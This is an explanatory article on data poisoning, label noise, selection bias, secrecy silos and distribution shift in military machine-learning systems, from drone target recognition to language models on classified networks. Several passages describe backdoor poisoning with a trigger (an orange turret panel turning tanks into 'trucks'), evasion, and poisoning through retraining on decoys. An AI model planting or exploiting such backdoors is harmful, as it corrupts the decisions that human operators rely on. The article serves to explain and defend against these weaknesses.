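# Data poisoning and poor data quality in military machine learning

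## How military machine-learning systems get and use data

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, combine intelligence from many sources and summarise documents. A machine-learning program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. These examples, called training data, usually pair an input with a label, such as a marked region of an image with the answer "tank". Mistakes in the examples carry over into the finished software, called a model. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to make the model behave as they want. More ordinary, accidental problems include blurred pictures, wrong labels, old records and terrain that nobody filmed.

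Civilian systems have these problems too, but war makes them worse because secrecy limits data sharing, the enemy hides and deceives, and an object in an image has often moved or burned before anyone can check what it was. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argued that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects in use are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict interferes with all of these conditions, so Holland Michel expected failures that would be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

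### Three kinds of system

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies military objects in images, radar or other sensor data. The best-known programme is Project Maven, which the US defence department set up in April 2017. By that December, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, its team had sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm that picked out objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses imagery for the US government, took over the imagery side in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven now detects and characterises objects in still images and video. Ukrainian crews use similar software. In RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, a project manager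 at the drone maker TAF Industries says it highlights anything whose outline resembles a vehicle or a camouflaged position, in case a tired operator misses it.

Fusion systems combine many sources into one picture for a commander. The same manager describes video from many aircraft arriving on shared servers, where algorithms look for patterns in the movement of enemy columns and supplies. SpaceNews reported that an NGA programme called ASPEN aims to combine computer vision with geographic information, large-scale data analysis and written intelligence reporting. A fusion system often takes a recognition model's output as input, so a tank mislabelled as a truck can enter the system with nothing to mark the label as doubtful. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence department website, warned that tampered data impair fusion for this reason, and advised militaries to rely on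 independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one channel does not disable the rest.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest machine-learning systems in military use. In December 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the War Department, opened a portal called GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. The department counted more than 1.3 million users after five months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the higher figure of almost 1.7 million in July. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on August 31. ChatGPT is used there for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Classified work is done outside the portal. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified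 networks, inside a Maven toolkit from the software company Palantir, when the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other firms in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September the department was about to move all classified work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Changing suppliers also changes the training data behind the answers analysts get, since each supplier chose most of the data for its own model.

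A language model gets data through training and retrieval. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, divides training into stages: a first pass over huge and only partly curated collections of internet text, then smaller sets of model answers, then human ratings of the output. In retrieval, software fetches stored documents for the model to use when it answers, without retraining it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that in early 2026 models on classified systems could read secret documents but did not learn from them, although the Pentagon was planning secure data centres for training models on such documents. If a document turns out to be false, deleting it from a retrieval store keeps it out of later answers, but deleting it does not change a model that has already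 trained on it.

Secrecy rules determine which data can reach which system. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels for the United States. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. Separate networks carry data at different levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret. Data move between them only through controlled gateways that filter the content. Cloud services have a parallel scale of "Impact Levels", on which 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, 6 covers secret data, and 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they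 reveal something that the individual items do not. This can apply to training sets, because ten thousand individually harmless photographs of roads, for example, can together show where an army's drones fly and what its analysts look for.

### The path of one image

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films the edge of a wood on a summer afternoon, and one frame shows a tank under the trees. The camera records the time, position and viewing angle with the picture, and any of these can be wrong. In C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*, NGA's director reported progress on geolocation, among other things. Dust or vibration may also blur the frame. The same tank looks very different by day and by night. The TAF manager told RBC-Ukraine that operators see a lot of detail by day, but nets and terrain hide vehicles easily. At night, crews rely on thermal cameras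 alone, which lose most of the detail but make a running engine stand out sharply against cold ground.

The frame then travels by radio. Software compresses the video to fit the available bandwidth, and this can erase the few pixels that distinguish a tank from a lorry at long range. Jamming can cut the stream. The video that gets through goes to a command post and into storage, where files lose their time stamps, units use different names for the same vehicle, and somebody with access can swap one picture for another. Provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled them and what was changed, would let an engineer notice the swap a year later.

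Next an annotator draws a box around the vehicle and types "tank". Labelling is slow and expensive. In August 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a request to industry worth more than 700 million dollars, which he called the largest for data labelling in the US government, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). The work went in 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, which sorts its data sets by type of sensor, according to StrategyPage's *Drone Video Used For Training* (2026). The firm is also to prepare 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026). Other labels come from NGA's own analysts, who annotate images all day and whose annotations the agency is turning into training data. These analysts may know the subject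 better than a contractor's staff, but they mark only what the day's task requires. An analyst looking for missile launchers may leave the tank without a box, and unless engineers allow for such gaps, the model is trained to treat the unmarked vehicle as background.

Engineers then assemble the training set. They remove duplicates, convert the images to a common format, and hold some back for testing. Hershkovitz points out that this cleaning can also remove the small irregularities that would have revealed tampering. After training, engineers run the model on the held-back images and count the errors. NGA started a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit computer vision models, so there is some formal check at this step. Testing catches only the errors that the test images can expose. If the same annotators made the same mistake in both the training and test images, a model that repeats the mistake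 is marked correct. Hershkovitz also notes that a competent attacker leaves accuracy on clean data intact so that the model passes.

In the field, the model processes images from new places, seasons and cameras. Some of these images are sent back, and engineers add recent ones to the archive and retrain the model. The cycle then starts again with a model that has helped to choose and label the data. This part of the cycle is getting shorter. Thomas (2026) reported in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. Arif lists sensors, communication links, storage and labelling points as places an attacker can target, all of which come before training.

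### What training does with the examples

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ for one training image and $y_i$ for its label. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for an image is from the label, and a lower number is better. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

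$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute NIST's reference work on attacks against machine-learning systems, describes supervised learning in the same terms. In practice, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to shift each parameter to reduce the loss, shifts it slightly, and repeats this many times.

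The formula contains only images and their labels. If an image of a tank is labelled "truck", parameters that produce "truck" score better, and training moves towards them exactly as it would if the label were right.

A small calculation shows when this does harm. Take a group of images that the model can distinguish from the rest but not from one another, say tanks under camouflage nets, and suppose that a share $q$ of them carries the wrong label "truck". Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to "tank" for this group. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, the average loss within the group is

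$$-(1-q)\ln p \;-\; q\ln(1-p)$$

and it is smallest at $p = 1-q$. The model reproduces the annotators' error rate as its own confidence. With one label in ten wrong, it still reports "tank", at 90 percent. With two in three wrong, it reports "truck".

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 tank images, 300 show tanks under nets, and annotators labeled 200 of those as trucks. Only 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a rate most project managers would welcome. Yet the model will classify tanks under nets as trucks, because most of its examples of them are labeled that way, and those are the tanks an enemy has tried to hide. A real network shares parameters between groups, so it follows this arithmetic only roughly, but for anyone buying labels, an overall error rate is still a poor guide unless the errors are spread evenly.

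Because every example counts equally in the average, a situation influences the model in proportion to the number of images of it in the training set. If one image in a hundred is thermal, a model that fails on every thermal image loses only one percentage point of accuracy. In a winter campaign where half the flights take place at night and use thermal cameras, the same model would fail on at least half of the images. An attacker can also exploit the averaging by calculating which few examples to alter for the largest effect.

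### Accident, poisoning and evasion

Distribution shift is a difference between the training examples and the conditions of use. In the earlier example of the tank at the edge of the wood, snowfall means that a vehicle that stood dark against green now stands dark against white. The summer examples are still sound, but they no longer resemble the conditions of use. Selection bias arises earlier, because some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the data. For example, drones that the enemy shoots down or jams early send back little video, so the archive over-represents tanks in weakly defended places. Label noise means errors in the labels. These may be random, as when a tired annotator clicks "truck" once by mistake, or systematic, as when every annotator follows written instructions to mark a vehicle under a net as a truck. The calculation above shows why systematic errors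 are the greater concern.

Data poisoning can produce the same wrong label on the same image as an accidental error, but it is deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Nobody can tell from one mislabelled tank whether a careless contractor or a hostile agent labelled it. Across many images, the two tend to look different because an attacker concentrates on the cases that matter, while careless errors follow no plan. However, biased labelling instructions also concentrate errors. Engineers can repair the errors they find without knowing who was responsible, but counter-intelligence officers need to know.

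A backdoor is a behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker adds training pictures of tanks with a small orange panel on the turret, all labelled "truck". The model still recognises ordinary tanks, and the test images contain no orange panels, so testing does not reveal the backdoor. Months later, enemy crews attach the panels to their tanks, and the model classifies them as trucks. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. The second requirement may be a serious obstacle for a criminal attacking a bank's software, but it is less of one for an army, which already owns the tanks it would modify.

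Evasion causes a trained model to make errors by changing its input, without altering the training data. A tank crew might paint a pattern on the hull that changes the model's output, or set up an inflatable tank for a drone to detect. Researchers have mostly studied small digital changes to ordinary photographs, though NIST's category of image data also includes radar and infrared. Once the crew washes off the paint, the model classifies the tank as well as it did before. Poisoning, by contrast, leaves a fault in the model's parameters, which passes to every unit that receives a copy.

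Retraining can turn evasion into poisoning. If the enemy sets out forty inflatable tanks and the model classifies them as real, this is evasion, because no training data have changed. But the drone's software may save the frames with the model's own answers as labels, because nobody has time to check them, and a month later engineers may add the frames to the training set. Training on these forty false examples makes the model more likely to mistake inflatables for tanks. The enemy has then altered the training data without using a computer, and may not have intended to. Hershkovitz warns that continual updates of this kind expose a system to manipulation while it is in service, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016 by talking to it. Tay learned from anonymous strangers, which no army would knowingly allow, so the case is better evidence that such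 manipulation can work than that it is likely in military systems.

If an analyst recognises the inflatables and relabels the frames "decoy", the frames become good training data for spotting the next deception rather than a source of error. The analyst must do this before the frames enter the training set, and learning in real time leaves very little opportunity for that check.

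## What secrecy and separate databases do to training data

An analyst who corrects the label on an image of a decoy improves the next model only if the corrected image reaches the engineers who train it. The image may sit on a network the engineers cannot log in to, or in a format their software cannot open. A data silo is a store of data that other units, agencies or allies cannot readily search or combine with their own. Armed forces have many silos, some because of secrecy rules and others because each service bought its own systems.

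The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed a long effort to connect the military services' command systems. Its April 2025 report, *Defense Command and Control*, describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read several screens and retype what they see into another system, partly because the data have different classification levels or formats. GAO called overly restrictive classification a significant hindrance, and the officials it interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The NOFORN marking, for example, bars all foreigners, including allies, and officials find it hard to remove even when they agree that it is too strict. One database critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia carries this marking, so the two allies cannot open it.

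### From many archives to one training set

Splitting data between owners leaves each with few examples of anything rare. Suppose five agencies each hold 60 images of an unusual missile launcher. If a model misses the launcher in 10 percent of one agency's images, an engineer can conclude only that the true miss rate is probably between about 5 and 20 percent. The same result on all 300 images would narrow the range to between about 7 and 14 percent. The agency's 60 images may also all come from one desert in one summer, in which case the miss rate elsewhere could be above even the wider range.

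Pooling the archives introduces new errors. One agency's annotators write "T-72", another's write "tank", and a third's write "armoured vehicle", which includes troop carriers. Engineers can merge everything under the broadest name and lose the distinctions, or guess the narrower name and record their guesses as labels. GAO found that the intelligence agencies and the defence department follow different data standards, and that proprietary software interfaces make their systems harder to connect. Retyping records adds mistakes and omits any information the new form has no field for.

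Secrecy can also make one report look like several. Suppose an agent reports a missile battery in a village, and three agencies each reword the report and file it without the agent's identity. Before any report, the probability of a battery there is 20 percent, and such a report is three times as likely if the battery exists as if it does not. One report raises the probability to 43 percent, while three independent ones would raise it to 87 percent. Without the agent's identity, a fusion system will treat the three reports as independent and give the higher figure. If the agent is wrong and the reports are used as training data, the error counts three times in the average loss. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the test set, the model is also tested on a report it was trained on, which inflates its score.

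Agencies classify information partly to protect their sources, but knowing the source would reveal which reports are duplicates. If agencies shared a serial number for each source, they could find many of the duplicates without naming anyone, although a number that recurs across many reports could help a reader work out who the source is.

An officer who strips down a report so that it can move to a less secret network may also remove other provenance details, such as the type of sensor and the exact time of collection. If the agency later learns that a sensor was faulty or that an agent worked for the enemy, engineers on the lower network then cannot find and remove the affected examples.

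Few people are in a position to notice errors in secret training data. Reading secret files requires a work reason as well as a clearance, and the most sensitive material is kept in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. An engineer who sees that a model fails on certain images may not be allowed to look at them, while an analyst who is allowed to, and would recognise the wrong label at once, may never learn that the model failed.

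Teams that cannot get enough secret data often install a model trained on public data on a secret network. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, point out that the large language models now used to help rank targets were trained mostly on the open internet, not on combat data. These models therefore face a distribution shift from the start. An abbreviation that means one thing on public websites may mean another in a signals report, and the error appears only after the model is installed. Secrecy then makes it hard for the analyst who finds the error to send the example to the supplier.

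### What auditors found in the Pentagon's data

The best public evidence on pooled US defence data concerns Advana, a repository that collects logistics, readiness and financial records from 437 systems and held about 65.7 petabytes in May 2025. *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026) examined its links to the 387 non-financial systems. The office that runs Advana had connected 78 of them without the required agreement on who is responsible for the data. The office also had no checks of its own that non-financial data arrived accurate and complete, although it ran such checks on financial data. When a transfer failed, the software produced an error message, but owners of the source systems received it only if they had signed up for notifications, and nobody actively told them that they had to.

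Twenty-nine people had privileged access that let them change the settings of these links or affect how data were processed. The paperwork for 26 of them did not support that access, and 14 contractor forms had expired, one as early as May 2019. Officials told the auditors that they had not thought the rules applied to such a large and complicated system, and also blamed staff turnover. Ten of the twelve recommendations remained unresolved when the audit came out in May 2026. The department rejected the call for agreements with all 78 systems and planned to write them only for systems with unusual requirements.

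The Department of War OIG did not test whether the records were correct, and all three systems it examined closely had set up their own checks. The audit therefore shows that errors could enter unnoticed, but not how many did. Advana's records are also very different from drone video. Still, Advana has a legal mandate, central funding and regular audits of its financial side, so smaller archives of target images are unlikely to have better controls.

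Sharing with allies has the same problems. Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies* reports that GAO found the department has struggled with over-classified space information for years. But defence officials told GAO that they had carried out 26 of 33 planned reforms to the process for releasing technology and information to allies, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). It is harder for outsiders to judge how well intelligence sharing works in the Pacific, because the Department of War OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) is classified and has no redacted version.

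### Data that nobody keeps

Some data never reach any archive. In June 2024 Lieutenant Artem Sherbinin, chief technology officer of the US Navy's AI task force, told a conference that each warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. According to Inside Defense (2024), he said the navy captured only tiny percentages of this data and so could not use it to train models. The main obstacle was onboard storage, not secrecy. If all 269 ships in Sherbinin's count produced data at that rate, they would fill a repository the size of Advana in under two days.

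Fighting has made the navy faster at getting data off its ships. When American crews began shooting down missiles over the Red Sea in October 2023, this took weeks or months. By the following summer, the navy was aiming for 24 hours. The amounts are still small. USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024) reports that the destroyer USS Mason sent home about five terabytes of data on its operations there. At Sherbinin's rate, that is 48 minutes of raw output, although the five terabytes probably included processed records, which are more useful per gigabyte.

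No navy could keep all the data its sensors collect, most of which would show empty sea. In AFCEA's *Data at the Edge*, Captain Jesse Black, commander of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the task as shedding data that are no longer wanted and retaining the rest. But people tend to want the data from a missile engagement and not from the quiet hours before it, when the radar showed fishing boats and birds, even though a model for spotting missiles needs both.

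The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA, 2021), a Washington think tank, reported that Israeli forces used machine learning to find likely command posts and rocket launchers during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. It found that the military lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target. Analysts had examined and rejected such cases, but the records "were not preserved". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) connects this finding with the Gospel, a system that, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack.

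JINSA's assessment otherwise strongly praises the Israeli military's technology, which makes this admission more credible. However, it does not measure the harm, and the practice may have changed since 2021. It also shows that sharing data between units is not enough, because sharing cannot recover records that analysts have thrown away. Before the fighting, Israeli military intelligence had already moved its sources into a single database, rewritten classification procedures and disbanded some units that would not cooperate.

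This is selection bias, and it has an exact form. Let $x$ be what the sensors show of a building, let $y$ be 1 for a target and 0 for anything else, and let $R=1$ mean that somebody recorded the case and kept it. Engineers want a model of $P(x,y)$, the mixture of buildings that exists in the city. They have examples only from

$$P(x,y \mid R=1)=\frac{P(R=1\mid x,y)\;P(x,y)}{P(R=1)}$$

The archive has the same distribution as the cases that occurred only if every kind of case has the same chance of being kept. Collecting more data under the same rules does not correct a mismatch, because it brings the model closer to the archive's distribution.

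### Ninety-seven percent in the archive, eight percent in the city

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An archive holds 1,000 confirmed targets and 250 buildings that analysts rejected. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90 percent of other buildings (its specificity). An army runs it on a district of 10,000 buildings, 100 of which are targets.

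| | Archive | District |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other buildings | 250 | 9,900 |
| Targets flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other buildings flagged | 25 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 97% | 8% |

The last row is the classifier's precision. Its accuracy is 90 percent in both columns, but the district has so many harmless buildings that the tenth it wrongly flags far outnumber the real targets. An officer who relied on the test report's figure of 97 percent precision would be wrong about eleven of every twelve flagged buildings.

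If the chance of being kept depends only on whether a building is a target, the archive distorts the odds by a fixed factor. Write $r_1$ for the chance that a target enters the archive and $r_0$ for the chance that another building does. Then

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x,R=1)}{P(y=0\mid x,R=1)}=\frac{r_1}{r_0}\cdot\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}$$

The odds of a target are 4 to 1 in the archive and 1 to 99 in the district, so the archive's odds are 396 times the district's. An engineer who knows this factor can correct the model's odds by dividing them by it. If nobody kept any rejected cases, as JINSA described, $r_0$ is zero and no correction exists.

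A model needs training examples of rejected cases, such as a bakery that looked suspicious because it had a large generator, to learn not to flag similar buildings. Engineers without these examples could photograph random buildings and label them all as harmless. If 1 building in 100 is a target, 99 percent of the labels would be correct, but most of the buildings would be easy cases, such as ordinary houses that no analyst would have looked at twice.

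An archive with few non-targets also can't show that the problem is gone. If a better model makes no mistakes on the 250 rejected buildings, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the district, that would mean about 118 false alarms against 90 real targets, so more than half the flags could still be wrong. This calculation also assumes that the 250 resemble the district's other buildings, which is doubtful when analysts chose them.

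Human review can catch false alarms if reviewers have the time. Members of one US army corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day, and thought AI tools might raise this to 5,000. With the classifier in the example, reviewers would have to reject 605 other buildings to find 55 real targets. Those rejections would be excellent training data, and keeping them would require little more than storage.

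### Training language models on secret documents

MIT Technology Review (2026) revealed in March that the Pentagon planned to have AI companies train military versions of their language models on secret documents, rather than only let the models retrieve them. According to The Decoder, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Earlier contracts for training on classified material had covered only older computer vision models.

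A defence official told MIT Technology Review that such models should be more accurate at certain tasks, but gave no figures. This is a reasonable expectation because training would reduce the mismatch between internet text and military work. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model could give better answers about a situation if it had learned from similar past cases that never became public.

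The main danger is a leak inside the military. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one such model, people could get information above their clearance. Training creates this risk because it spreads the content of many documents across the model's parameters without keeping their markings in a form that software can check. A retrieval system, by contrast, can compare each document's markings with the reader's permissions before showing it. A filter could block known code names in the model's answers, but it would probably miss a paraphrase.

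Training a separate model for each group of readers, on only what that group may see, would bring back the silos and small samples. With ten compartments that people can join in any combination, there are 1,023 possible groups, and each model gets only part of the data. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the general problem a catch-22 in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, since too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the tools less useful. Several companies sell retrieval with strict access controls as a solution. This limits leaks, but it doesn't train the underlying model on any more military material.

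The Pentagon planned to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Such a test can show whether specialised training improves accuracy, but not whether secrets cross between compartments, because the test data contain no secrets.

By September, officials had described progress in using models on classified networks, but not in training them on classified data. Vincent reported, citing Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the move away from Anthropic's models was about 90 percent complete. Even for unclassified work, the Pentagon approved ChatGPT only after months of security testing, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. Training on secret data would make the next change of supplier more expensive, because the department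 would have to repeat the training, since parameters trained for one company's model do not fit another's.

### Using AI to decide what is secret

If many documents are overclassified, lowering the classification of some would release training data without new collection. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for managing classification, to begin on a small scale within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the tools come from the Air Force and are called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Feinberg wrote that current procedures produce wrong classifications and trap vital data in "stovepipes" (silos). If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions,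 which specially designated officials have made until now.

In an August notice to industry, the Air Force had said that hundreds of officials make the decisions with old software, that error rates are high, and that about 140 million paper pages are waiting. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce over-classification and mislabelling, and that most information is probably not very sensitive. Wallin also warned that software can misclassify faster than people do, and that releases that are harmless individually may together reveal a secret more quickly.

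The Pentagon did not immediately name the models behind the pilot, and much depends on how they are trained. If engineers train them on past decisions, the models would learn reviewers' habit of over-classifying and repeat it faster. Having experts decide a sample of documents afresh would give better labels, but the pilot is supposed to save those experts' time. Over-classification is also much easier to correct than wrongful release, because a reviewer can release an image later but nobody can recall one that an enemy has copied.

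### The case for closed data

Secrecy also protects training data. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model might train on, but an outsider must get into a classified archive before altering it. Jennifer Swanson, then the US Army's software acquisition chief, made this argument in 2024 in Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She described every commercial language model that learns from the internet as already "poisoned", and wanted the military to train its own on verified data behind a firewall. Her use of "poisoned" is too broad, since much of what is false on the internet is there by accident, but she is right about the difference in access.

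A closed archive is also harder for an enemy to study. An enemy who obtained the training images could see that none show tanks in snow, or could train a copy of the model and test camouflage against it for months. The risk grows with every partner who holds a copy of the images. Ukraine therefore lets allies train models on its combat videos but not take the videos away, as Steckler and Winter-Levy describe.

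The protection secrecy gives depends on how well people keep the secrets. The US agency that oversees contractors with classified material recorded more than 800 security violations and 1,000 open vulnerabilities in one fiscal year, according to *GAO Urges DOD To Boost Risk Management At Agency* (Lotshaw, 2026). Insiders can also change data, and the expired access forms at Advana illustrate that risk. A firewall does not keep out pictures of decoys such as inflatable tanks, because they enter the secret archive through the proper channel. In 2024, Swanson did not believe that the army's own data were poisoned, but also asked how anyone would know. Only the few people cleared to open a closed archive can check the data in it.

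## Noise, missing footage and changing conditions on the battlefield

An engineer with clearance for every file still has only what the sensors recorded. Darkness, smoke, the camera's software and jammed radio links all remove detail from the stored images. Some footage never arrives, and it tends to be footage of the places an army most needs to know about.

### How recordings degrade

Light reaches a camera as separate particles, and a pixel that collects $N$ of them on average has random noise of about $\sqrt{N}$. Cutting the light to a hundredth therefore cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth, and brightening the dark picture also brightens the noise. Smoke scatters visible light and reduces contrast. Infrared passes through thin smoke more easily, but armies also make smoke that blocks it.

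Thermal cameras work at night, but they need a difference in temperature between an object and its background. A parked tank cools through the evening and for a while is about as warm as the ground around it, which engineers call thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, tested software that looks for flying drones in thermal video. The software missed 38 percent of drones when there was no crossover and 65 percent when there was. Backgrounds and target sizes also varied between the two groups, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

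The camera's software then reduces the sensor's thousands of brightness levels to 256 shades of grey. With the simplest mapping, if a scene runs from 0 to 30 degrees, each shade covers about 0.12 degrees, and a tank two degrees warmer than the grass differs from it by 17 shades. If a fire that reads 150 degrees enters the frame, the difference shrinks to three shades. Many cameras readjust the mapping for every frame. In one sequence, the detector lost a drone when the contrast jumped, though the drone was still visible. Data sets rarely document the mapping, and without it nobody can recover the original measurement.

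Compression and jamming damage footage on its way to storage. Video software usually sends a complete picture only occasionally and just the changes in between, so if interference destroys part of a complete picture, the video is smeared until the next one arrives. Many recorders also print the time, heading or aiming marks onto the image. Lenhard and colleagues found that some of these characters covered a drone and that the detector mistook others for drones. Damaged equipment adds other defects, such as dead pixels or blur from a knocked lens.

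Even when two cameras both work properly, a detector trained on one can do worse on images from the other. The German team had data from two thermal cameras that filmed the same flights from different viewpoints. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. On the sharper camera's images, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.69, and one trained on the other camera scored 0.46. On the other camera's images, the detector trained on the sharper camera scored almost as well as the one trained on that camera. Microphones have the same problem. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), recordings from a second microphone formed a separate cluster inside the model, while the sound of the drones hardly changed with the season.

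### Footage that never arrives

Electronic warfare and other countermeasures defeat a large share of drone missions in Ukraine, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy, so the data can severely underrepresent well-defended places.

Suppose an army flies 50 reconnaissance missions over weakly defended ground and 50 over strongly defended ground. It gets usable video from 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The archive then holds 45 recordings of weakly defended ground and 10 of strongly defended ground, so strong defences appear in 18 percent of the recordings although half the flights were over them.

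Flight logs survive when the video does not, which allows a partial repair. An engineer can give each recording a weight $w$ equal to one divided by its group's chance of coming back, so that the 10 rare recordings count as 50. This makes the results less certain. The weighted archive is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{100^2}{306}\approx 33$$

equally weighted recordings, although it contains 55. The repair also assumes that the 10 surviving recordings resemble the 40 lost ones. They may not, since a drone may have come back because the crew below had no jammer or had switched it off. And if no drone comes back from a place, there is nothing to weight.

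When drone video is lost, other sensors can fill some of the gap. Project Maven began training models on satellite photographs in 2020, and Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that satellites are harder than drones to jam or shoot down. But a satellite image shows a tank from above, usually in less detail, so it does not fully replace the video.

Researchers without access to military archives depend on footage that somebody chose to publish. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) assembled 18,421 test frames from Telegram, X and YouTube, picking clips with two or more vehicles. Units have little reason to post a flight that found an empty field or ended in static, so a test set like this probably makes the software look more accurate than it is.

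### Three kinds of change

A model can also fail on perfect recordings if the world has changed since training. With $x$ for an image and $y$ for the correct label, the mixture of cases factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Each kind of change affects a different factor and needs a different repair.

Snowfall mainly changes the inputs, $P(x)$. White backgrounds become common, but the correct label for a clear picture of a tank is the same with or without snow, so $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. If the training set has some snow images, engineers can give each one more weight, by the factor $P_{\text{use}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$. If it has none, the denominator is zero and they need new images.

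The frequency of targets, $P(y)$, changes when an army moves 300 tanks into a district that had ten. Each tank looks as it did before, so $P(x\mid y)$ is constant, but the right answer for a doubtful image shifts. Say engineers trained a model on trucks of which half were military, and it gives one truck a 90 percent chance of being military. On a road where only one truck in twenty is military, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to

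$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.47$$

or a probability of 32 percent. The arithmetic is easy once somebody knows the new frequency. Before an offensive, that is the number the enemy is trying to hide.

The hardest change to notice is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the probability that an object with a given appearance belongs to a given class. Suppose 100 green trucks pass a crossroads each week and 90 belong to the army. The army then switches to civilian vans and sells its old trucks to farmers, so 100 green trucks still pass each week but only 30 are military. Software that monitors the images for anything unusual will miss the change because the images are the same, and only new labels will reveal it.

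Russian crews often add cages, makeshift plating or camouflage structures to their tanks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A model trained on older pictures may not recognise these tanks, because one covered in sheet metal can have the outline of a farm shed.

All of these changes can happen in the same winter, when snow covers the ground, frozen fields let more tanks leave the roads, and crews drape their vehicles in white.

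### A good score before a winter campaign

Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of summer images and 60 percent of snow images. If $s$ is the share of snow images, its overall accuracy is

$$A(s)=0.95\,(1-s)+0.60\,s$$

A model scores 88 percent accuracy on a test set that is 80 percent summer data. A force that does 90 percent of its fighting in snow gets 63.5 percent accuracy from the same model, so the error rate triples from 12 to 36.5 percent. Nobody falsified the data. Accuracy fell because the test set had a different mix of seasons from the one the force fights in.

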